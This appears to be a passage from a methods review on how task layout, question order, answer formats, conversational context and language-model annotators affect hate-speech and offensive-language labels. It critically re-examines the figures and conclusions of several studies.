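The classifiers' predictions do differ systematically between the single-screen layout and the other four, but only for offensive language. Classifiers trained on the other four layouts agreed closely with one another on offensive language, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.90. Their agreement with the classifier trained on single-screen labels was only 0.68 to 0.75. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than the comparison of three-worker majorities, because a classifier learns from thousands of labels, which averages out much of the noise from individual workers. For hate speech, the single-screen classifier agreed with the others about as well as they agreed among themselves.

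The choice of test labels also changed the scores. On test labels collected with the single-screen layout, classifiers for offensive language scored below average, while classifiers for hate speech scored highest. A team that uses one layout throughout might therefore attribute a result to its classifier when it is partly due to the layout used to collect the test labels.

Kern and colleagues found no layout clearly superior and suggested using several in one job. This makes sense if the requester has no reason to prefer one. In a prescriptive job, the requester could instead use only the layout that brings workers' labels closest to the guideline writers' own.

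### When one answer saves a question

*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 1,007 Prolific workers labeled the same 20 tweets. Some workers chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither. Others answered up to two yes-or-no questions, and could skip the second by giving certain answers to the first. Half of the experiment's six versions also had a "don't know" option.

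Kern and colleagues give the resulting rates. The last column below is 100% minus those rates and may include some "don't know" answers.

| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | Neither (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first; offensive only after "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive first; hate speech only after "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

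When the question about hate speech came first, workers who answered "yes" skipped the second question, and this version had the most hate speech labels. When the question about offensive language came first, workers who answered "no" skipped the second question, and this version had the most tweets with neither label. In both cases, the answer that let workers skip a question became more common, as we would expect if they were trying to minimize effort.

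Workers may also have answered sincerely. Some in the study by Li and colleagues may have reserved "offensive" for crude language, and a worker who did so would answer "no" for a politely worded racist tweet. In the version with the offensive question first, that worker would then never see the hate speech question for that tweet.

In the later experiment by Kern and colleagues, everyone in the two-screen versions answered both questions, and the gap in hate speech labels between the two orders was 1.4 points. In the earlier experiment, where workers could skip a question, the gap was 7.3 points. This suggests that skipping, or the loss of tweets at the first question, caused most of the earlier order effect. The comparison isn't exact, since the earlier experiment used only 20 tweets, which may have been unusual.

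The order of the tweets had a larger effect. Workers labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time when they had just seen less hateful tweets, but only 33% of the time when they had just seen more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, in which a mild insult, for example, seems milder after a death threat.

Contrast could affect other parts of a job too. If the opening quiz consists of extreme gold items, workers may start out less likely to label ordinary insults as offensive. Shuffling the items separately for each worker keeps the same tweet from always following a shocking one, but it doesn't remove the effect of a sample full of hate speech. Workers labelling comments by blocked Wikipedia users, for instance, might excuse a remark they would have marked as an attack among random comments.

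Beck also reports that non-native English speakers in this experiment labelled significantly fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did, although all of them lived in the United States. This fits the possibility that native speakers in the Wikipedia job used the "attack" label more freely, but it doesn't show which group was right.

### Yes-or-no labels, rating scales and comparisons

Requesters also decide what kind of answer to collect. Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, tested three formats on 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. They ran a separate Figure Eight job for each, with at least three workers per item and gold items from experts on the research team:

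- Workers answered yes or no to whether the tweet contained hate speech.
- Workers rated the tweet from +1 (positive) through 0 (neutral or unclear) to −3 (open incitement or an attack on the group).
- Workers saw four tweets and picked the most and least hateful, a method called best-worst scaling.

Each tweet appeared in four sets of four, alongside different tweets each time. Poletto and colleagues calculated its score as in *Ruddit*, from how often workers picked it as most or least hateful. Picking the most and least hateful tweets in a set settles five of the six comparisons between its tweets, all but the order of the middle two.

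The platform gave each item a confidence score, which was 1 when all the workers who annotated the item agreed. About 70% of the yes-or-no labels scored 1, compared with 25% of the ratings and about 40% of the best-worst results. Poletto and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable. The formats differ in how often workers would agree by chance.

| Format | Full agreement | Expected if three workers answered at random (calculated) |
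|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | about 70% | 60% |
| Five-point rating | 25% | 4–15% |
| Best-worst | about 40% | 6% at most |

The yes-or-no format has the highest raw agreement, but that is only about ten percentage points above chance, while best-worst scaling is more than 30 points above it. Only about 16% of tweets received the label "hate speech" in the yes-or-no job, so three people answering at random at that rate would usually all say no. On a five-point scale, chance agreement depends on how evenly workers use the points. In best-worst scaling, workers choose from four tweets, so three random picks for the most hateful would coincide only one time in sixteen. These comparisons with chance are rough because Poletto and colleagues don't explain how the platform combined the two best-worst choices into one score.

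Full agreement is also a strict standard for a rating scale because it counts close ratings, such as −1 and −2, as disagreement, while alpha can treat them as partial agreement.

With best-worst scaling, workers can agree on which tweet is worse without agreeing on where hate speech begins. The requester decides that instead, by choosing a cut-off to turn the scores into labels. In this experiment, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from about 4% to over 40%, depending on the cut-off.

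Poletto and colleagues conclude that best-worst labels are slightly better for training a classifier, partly because they gave higher F1 scores for hate speech, with a best score of 0.60 compared with 0.35 for yes-or-no labels. But the 0.60 came from using a cut-off that counted 45% of tweets as hateful. Calling every tweet hateful would have given an F1 of 0.62 on those labels, and only 0.27 on the yes-or-no labels. The average F1 over both classes is a better guide, and it differed only slightly (0.644 against 0.627).

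Rating took about twice as long as answering yes or no for almost the same pay, and best-worst scaling took the most time and money. The extra time and money are easier to justify when requesters need to know which posts are worst, for example to decide what moderators should read first, than when they only need yes-or-no labels.

### Showing the conversation

With any of these formats, the worker may see a post on its own. Phipps complained that the Wikipedia comments came without the earlier comments in the discussion, and experiments have since tested how much this matters.

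Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, collected 6,846 Reddit replies, each with its parent (the comment it answered). Mechanical Turk workers labelled each reply as hate, counter-hate (opposing someone else's hate) or neutral. In one phase, 375 workers saw the parent before the reply, with a short delay to make them read it. In the other, 299 different workers saw only the reply.

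Workers labeled the reply "Found the short guy!" neutral when they saw it alone, but hate when they could see that it mocked a man for complaining about tall people's seats. The label for "You're a sick person" changed from hate to counter-hate when workers saw that it answered an abusive comment. The table groups replies by the label they received with the parent comment shown, and gives the labels they received without it.

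| Label with the parent | Hate without it | Counter-hate without it | Neutral without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

In Yu, Blanco and Hong's study, annotators labelled 28% of replies as hate, 23% as counter-hate and 49% as neutral when the parent comment was visible. Combining these shares with the table implies that about 38% of labels changed, which is a large share but less than the majority the paper reports.

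Some of those changes would have happened anyway because different workers labeled the replies. We can't estimate how many from the reported agreement, because the researchers had deleted low-scoring workers' labels until alpha reached 0.6. But a change of workers alone should move about as many replies into a category as out of it. Hiding the parent removed the counter-hate label from about 17% of all replies and added it to only 6%, which roughly halved the category. The paper doesn't mention random assignment, so the two groups of workers may have differed in other ways, but we would expect fewer counter-hate labels when workers can't see the hate that a reply opposes.

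*Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) compared the same annotators' labels with and without context. The annotators were ten master's students employed in Slovenia, not crowd workers. All were fluent but non-native English speakers, and each had already labelled about 20,000 English comments. They labelled 10,759 YouTube comments and replies as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. In the first round, they read whole discussions under each video. In the second, at least two weeks later, they saw isolated comments in random order. Two students labelled each comment in each round, and nobody saw the same comment twice.

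| Median alpha | With the discussion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All comments and replies | 0.617 | 0.582 |
| Opening comments | 0.617 | 0.607 |
| Replies | 0.600 | 0.548 |

Eight of the ten students agreed more with the others when they could see the discussion (p = 0.014). The gain was clearer for replies, which depend more on what came before, than for opening comments, where it was small enough to be due to chance.

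Ljubešić and colleagues ran the round with context first so that any benefit from practice would favour the isolated comments. Boredom in the second round would have had the opposite effect, which is a reasonable concern given the evidence from two-pass layouts. The order of the comments also differed between rounds. Two annotators who read a whole angry thread may both judge all its comments more harshly, so some of the small gain in agreement could come from this shared impression rather than a better understanding of each comment.

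Context hardly changed the overall rates, with the students calling 71.6% of comments acceptable when they saw the discussion and 74.1% when they didn't. It mattered more for the rare violent category. In comparisons of individual labels between rounds, 62 went from violent with context to acceptable without it, while 23 went the other way. For example, one comment suggested disinfecting "the room" with a bomb. Both students who could see that the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress labeled the comment violent, and both who saw only the comment labeled it acceptable.

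Showing annotators the discussion had a much larger effect on Reddit than on YouTube, probably because the samples and labels differed. Yu, Blanco and Hong searched Reddit for conversations containing hate words and asked annotators about counter-hate, which only makes sense in relation to another comment. Most of the YouTube comments were harmless with or without the discussion.

Ljubešić and colleagues recommend always labelling hate speech within its conversation, since showing annotators the discussion costs about the same as leaving it out. This is good advice for recording what a comment meant to its readers. But if the classifier will see only single comments, it won't be able to infer some of those labels from the text. For example, its training data would include "You're a sick person" labelled as counter-hate in one conversation and as hate in another. The requester should therefore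 give the classifier the parent comment too. Yu, Blanco and Hong found that their classifiers did significantly better with it.

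## Tests with language models as annotators

In most of the experiments described so far, changing the task also meant changing the workers, so researchers had to separate the effect of the task from ordinary differences between people. A language model can cheaply label the same posts under every version of the task. Reiter and colleagues paid $12.33 to have GPT-5.4 label 3,000 tweets three times, one tweet per prompt. The same work cost 73 cents with GPT-4o-mini. At these prices, a requester can try dozens of versions of a guideline before paying any workers.

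Results from a model don't show how human workers would label the same tweets. A model that receives each tweet in a fresh prompt has no earlier tweets to compare it with and doesn't get tired, so it can't reproduce the contrast and fatigue effects seen in workers. Running it a thousand times is also more like questioning one person a thousand times than questioning a thousand people. If a model's labels change when a sentence in the guideline changes, that sentence is worth testing on workers, who may read it quite differently.

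### Layout effects in models and people

Reiter and colleagues gave seven models the tweets that Kern and colleagues had used to test five layouts on people. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to GPT-5.4. The definitions stayed the same, but the prompts varied in three ways: whether they asked about offensive language and hate speech separately or together (and in which order), whether they contained one tweet or six, and whether they asked for a confidence score. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of the 12 resulting designs.

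When the design stayed the same, the models mostly repeated their labels, with a median kappa of 0.91 between runs. The median fell to 0.76 between designs. The table shows the average change in the share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful, in percentage points.

| Change in the prompt | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions together, offensive first, instead of separately | +2.7 | +2.3 |
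| Both questions together, hate speech first, instead of separately | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| Request for a confidence score | +2.3 | −1.0 |
| Six tweets instead of one | −5.9 | +1.8 |

The effects varied widely between models. The share of tweets that Llama 3.1 8B labelled offensive fell by 20 points when it received six at a time, and without that model the average drop would be 3.5 points instead of 5.9. None of the four changes moved GPT-5.4's rates by more than 3.6 points. The choice of model mattered more than any of the four changes. On the same tweets, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

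Reiter and colleagues compared models with people using the six designs without confidence scores, since nobody had asked the workers for any. The standard deviation of the offensive rate across designs was 4.6 points for models and 3.3 for people, and for hate speech it was 5.1 and 2.7. Part of this gap may come from the choice of designs, because no human layout showed a worker six tweets at once.

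On individual tweets, however, the models were at least as stable as the human panels. Their median kappa between designs was 0.76, while the majority labels from different human layouts had alphas of 0.48 to 0.74. The models' rates can still vary more because their label changes tend to go in one direction. A new prompt that makes a model slightly stricter will remove the label from many borderline tweets and add it to few. Much of the change between human panels comes from replacing the workers, which adds about as many labels as it removes.

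Reiter and colleagues report that showing both questions together lowered the offensive rate by 6.0 points in people but raised it by 2.7 points in models. However, the model figure comes from prompts that put the offensive question first, whereas the workers' screen put the hate speech button first. With hate speech first, the models' rate rose by only 1.1 points on average, and it fell in two of the seven, including GPT-5.4, as it did in people. A requester therefore can't use a model to predict even whether a layout will raise or lower workers' offensive rate.

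A model's stated confidence helps somewhat in finding unstable labels. Reiter and colleagues used AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, to measure how well low confidence identified the tweets whose label changed between designs. The AUC was 0.93 for GPT-5.4 on both kinds of label and between 0.68 and 0.93 for other models. But confidence can't be used to predict how far a different design would move the overall rate. Confidence also depends on the design. For offensive language, it fell by an average of 6.6 points when the tweets came in groups of six.

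### Changing the rule or only its wording

Changing a definition's meaning also changes its wording. To separate the two effects, *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) compared labels under competing definitions with labels under paraphrases of a single definition. It tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 on six concepts, including terrorism, fake news and hate speech. For every concept and model, switching definitions changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as paraphrasing did.

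Hate speech labels were the least sensitive to the definition, with as few as 2.9% changing in one model. The models may still have followed the definitions, because the 600 comments were a random sample from a Jigsaw collection in which only about 8% of comments are toxic. If two definitions differed on half of the toxic comments and none of the others, they would produce different labels for only about 4% of the sample. A sample with more borderline comments would be a better test.

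Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, used datasets with more offensive content and gave models definitions that didn't match the task. They ran nine models on five datasets, including OLID and the tweet dataset of Davidson and colleagues. Each model labelled posts given only the concept's name, then the dataset's own definition, and then definitions from elsewhere. Two of these outside definitions were narrow and counted only attacks on people's group identity. Two others were broad: Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment and one from online gaming that included sarcasm and veiled insults.

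The models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too few posts with narrow definitions and 9 to 13 points too many with broad ones. On comments from Fox News that annotators had labelled for identity-based hatred, accuracy was 78.4% with the Twitter definition of hate speech and 61.6% with the gaming definition.

Casanova and colleagues conclude that the definition affects accuracy more than the choice of model does, and their results support this, though by a smaller margin than the one they cite. They compare a 17-point difference between definitions with an average difference of 5 points between models, but the 17 points come from the Fox News comments alone. On the other four datasets, the best and worst of the borrowed definitions were 6 to 8 points apart, so the average over all five is about 9.

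### When models keep to their own sense of a word

Giving the models the right definition changed 11.3% of their labels but raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. With two possible labels, every change either fixes an error or creates one, so the definition must have corrected about 6.5 labels in every 100 and introduced errors in about 4.8. Without it, the models made about 20 errors per 100 labels, so it corrected roughly a third of them. Casanova and colleagues report a similar figure, 34.8%, across all their prompts, which seem to include those with the wrong definition.

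The model was often confident in the errors that remained. Added instructions or examples corrected 52% of the wrong labels given with 60–70% confidence, but 21% of those given with more than 90%. In another test, Casanova and colleagues added examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider, which together corrected only 8.5% of the high-confidence errors.

They also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how closely the explanation resembled each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition labelled that dataset more accurately (correlation 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). Three measures of whether a model had memorised the posts showed no such link with accuracy. This fits the idea that models label posts using a sense of "toxic" they have already learned, and that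 a definition works best when it is close to that sense.

However, an "error" in these tests is a disagreement with the dataset's label, and the original workers did not always follow the definition either. Davidson and colleagues' workers, for example, tended to label sexist slurs as merely offensive, so a model that labels one as hateful may be applying the written definition better than they did. Some of the persistent errors could be cases like this, which makes them weak evidence that the models didn't follow the definition. The change in how many posts the models flagged is better evidence that they responded to it, because that count doesn't depend on the workers' labels.

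The models are also fairly old, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely. Smaller models can be erratic. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), adding one general definition of hate speech changed the average F1 over both classes by −8.3 to +23.6 points, depending on the dataset and model. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, found that models usually repeated their answers over three runs, but less reliably when the definition contained an exception.

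### Laws, platform rules and constructed definitions

One way to avoid the problem of old labels is to change the reference answers along with the definition. Bunovska did this in *The Alignment of Large Language Models’ Responses to Subjective Variations*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology dated June 20, 2026. The thesis compares Bulgarian and Croatian law, the policies of Meta and Reddit, and two definitions built from the criteria of Khurana and colleagues. Khurana was one of the thesis supervisors.

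The 3,634 test sentences already had tags for features such as the targeted group and the kind of attack. Bunovska used these tags to work out the right label under each definition. The Bulgarian definition, for instance, doesn't list gender, so a sentence attacking women does not count as hate speech under it. Two small models, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B, then labelled every sentence with and without each definition. The table gives the share of non-hateful sentences that they labelled hateful.

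| Definition | Flan-T5: without → with | Qwen: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian law | 66% → 54% | 82% → 77% |
| Croatian law | 43% → 29% | 66% → 56% |
| Meta | 43% → 32% | 66% → 70% |
| Reddit | 54% → 39% | 74% → 68% |
| Criteria, inclusions only | 60% → 51% | 78% → 77% |
| Criteria, with exclusions | 60% → 49% | 78% → 78% |

The figures without a definition vary because the answer key varies. Most definitions reduced false alarms, but many false alarms remained. Given the Bulgarian definition, Flan-T5 still flagged more than half of the sentences that the definition does not cover, and Qwen flagged more than three-quarters.

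Flan-T5's false alarms fell by 9 to 15 points under all six definitions, so part of the effect may come from giving it any definition. The same pattern would appear if the model just flagged less content overall. Scoring the labels produced under Croatian law against the Bulgarian key, and vice versa, would show how much the content of each definition contributed.

Bunovska concludes that laws and platform rules generally guided the models better than the constructed definitions did. The evidence is weak, because no definition raised F1 by as much as 0.05, the thesis includes no significance tests, and for Flan-T5 both constructed definitions raised F1 more than Croatian law or Meta's policy did. The two models have about 3 billion parameters each, which is very small by current standards. The method of relabelling the sentences for each definition is more useful than the ranking of definitions,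 and a requester could repeat it with a current model.

### Models on the human severity scale

Annotators given identical instructions still differ in how readily they call something hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol measured this difference among language models using the severity scale from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, on which lower severity means a greater readiness to flag. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the corpus's ten questions about 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human ratings.

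All nine models had a lower severity than the median human rater. So do half of human raters, so this doesn't put the models outside the human range. But a requester who replaces a mixed crowd with one of these models should expect more comments to be rated hateful. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to have a higher severity (correlation 0.52), closer to that of the typical human rater.

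The difference also depended on the question. All nine models were readier to call a comment hate speech than their overall severity would predict, but generally less ready to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. After looking at the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally than people do but apply the general label more broadly. A job with the single question "Is this hate speech?" would then exaggerate the difference between models and people.

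Reversing the order of the questions, so that the one about genocide came first, made the four least capable of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answer. For the most affected, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds fell by a factor of 1.84, which would lower a 50% chance of choosing that answer to 35%.

Every model was more likely than the human scale predicted to give hateful ratings to comments targeting Muslims, and most were less likely than predicted to do so for comments targeting gay people. Because the scale uses human ratings as its reference, it can't show whether the models or the human raters treated these groups unevenly.

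### Human and model labels as training data

Models can also replace crowd workers as annotators. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compares classifiers trained to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Some were trained on 3,800 comments labelled by crowd workers, and others on labels from GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5. All the annotators answered the same two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The table averages the results across four kinds of classifier.

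| Source of the training labels | Comments | Cost of labels | Average F1 over both classes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 3,800 | $316 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3,800 | own hardware | 0.710 |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | own hardware | 0.735 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as good for training as the workers' when the number of comments was the same. Three of the four classifiers did better with the larger set, and the fourth did worse.

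This comparison is between a model and individual workers rather than a panel. Only one worker labelled each training comment, and the six workers differed a great deal. The strictest marked 37% of comments in the main round as hostile, and the most lenient marked 16%. The test labels came from the majority vote of three or six of the same workers. Using three workers per training comment would probably have produced better labels, but it would have cost three times as much. The study also still needed people, because it used their majority labels to judge the model's labels.

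The paper notes that GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of the whole pool as hostile, close to the 21.7% that workers marked in the test set. But the researchers had deliberately oversampled likely hostile comments for the human sample, drawing 40% of it from comments that an earlier GPT-5.2 prompt had flagged, although that prompt had flagged only 30% of the pool. Workers confirmed about half of those flags. On these figures, workers would have marked roughly 17% of the whole pool, so GPT-5.2 flagged more than they would have, as we would expect from the severity scale.

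The earlier prompt asked only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and flagged 30.2% of the pool. At 3,800 comments, classifiers trained on its labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower than those trained on the two-question labels. The researchers attribute the difference to splitting the question, which makes the model judge topic and hostility separately. That may be right, but the definition also changed. The single-question prompt counted opposition to immigration policies and calls for stricter borders as anti-immigrant, while the two-question prompt asked about negative portrayals of the groups themselves. A broader definition would also produce more flags. To isolate the effect of the split, the researchers would have to use the same definition in both prompts.

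Classifiers trained on model labels were more confident in their errors than those trained on the workers' labels. With the workers' labels, 2–14% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 11–30% with the larger GPT-5.2 set and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's. Some of this difference may come from training on six times as many comments. A platform that sends only low-confidence decisions to human moderators would miss more errors if its classifier were trained on model labels.

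### Workers who see a model's suggestion

A common compromise is to let a model propose labels and have people check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 Prolific workers, who identified themes such as reasons for getting vaccinated rather than offensive content. Five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York. Some workers saw no suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's, either as text or as options already highlighted.

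The workers' majority labels included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen when workers saw no suggestions, and 81–87% when they did. Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. They took longer with suggestions, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of majority labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels from workers who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the workers' labels had moved closer to those answers.

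Some of the new labels may have been improvements. Workers had to consider 20 labels for each excerpt, and a suggestion could remind them of one they had overlooked. But the experiment has no independent expert labels for the same excerpts, so there is no way to tell whether the suggestions were useful reminders or workers just went along with them. Suggestions may also have less effect on labels for offensive content, where workers often have firm opinions before they start.

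Majority vote gives little protection against the influence of a model's suggestion, because every worker on an item sees the same one. Suppose 30% of workers would call a condescending comment an attack without a suggestion. A panel of five would then label it an attack 16% of the time. If the model's suggestion is "attack" and half of the remaining workers accept it, 65% of workers will choose that label, and a panel of five will do so 76% of the time. Agreement between workers may also rise, as it can when they consult the same model without saying so.

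Gold items can have the same problem. If a requester takes them from labels that workers made with a model's help, the quiz will favour applicants who label attacks as the model does, including those who secretly use a model to answer. Model suggestions do less harm in training data, provided that people produce the test labels and gold items without them.
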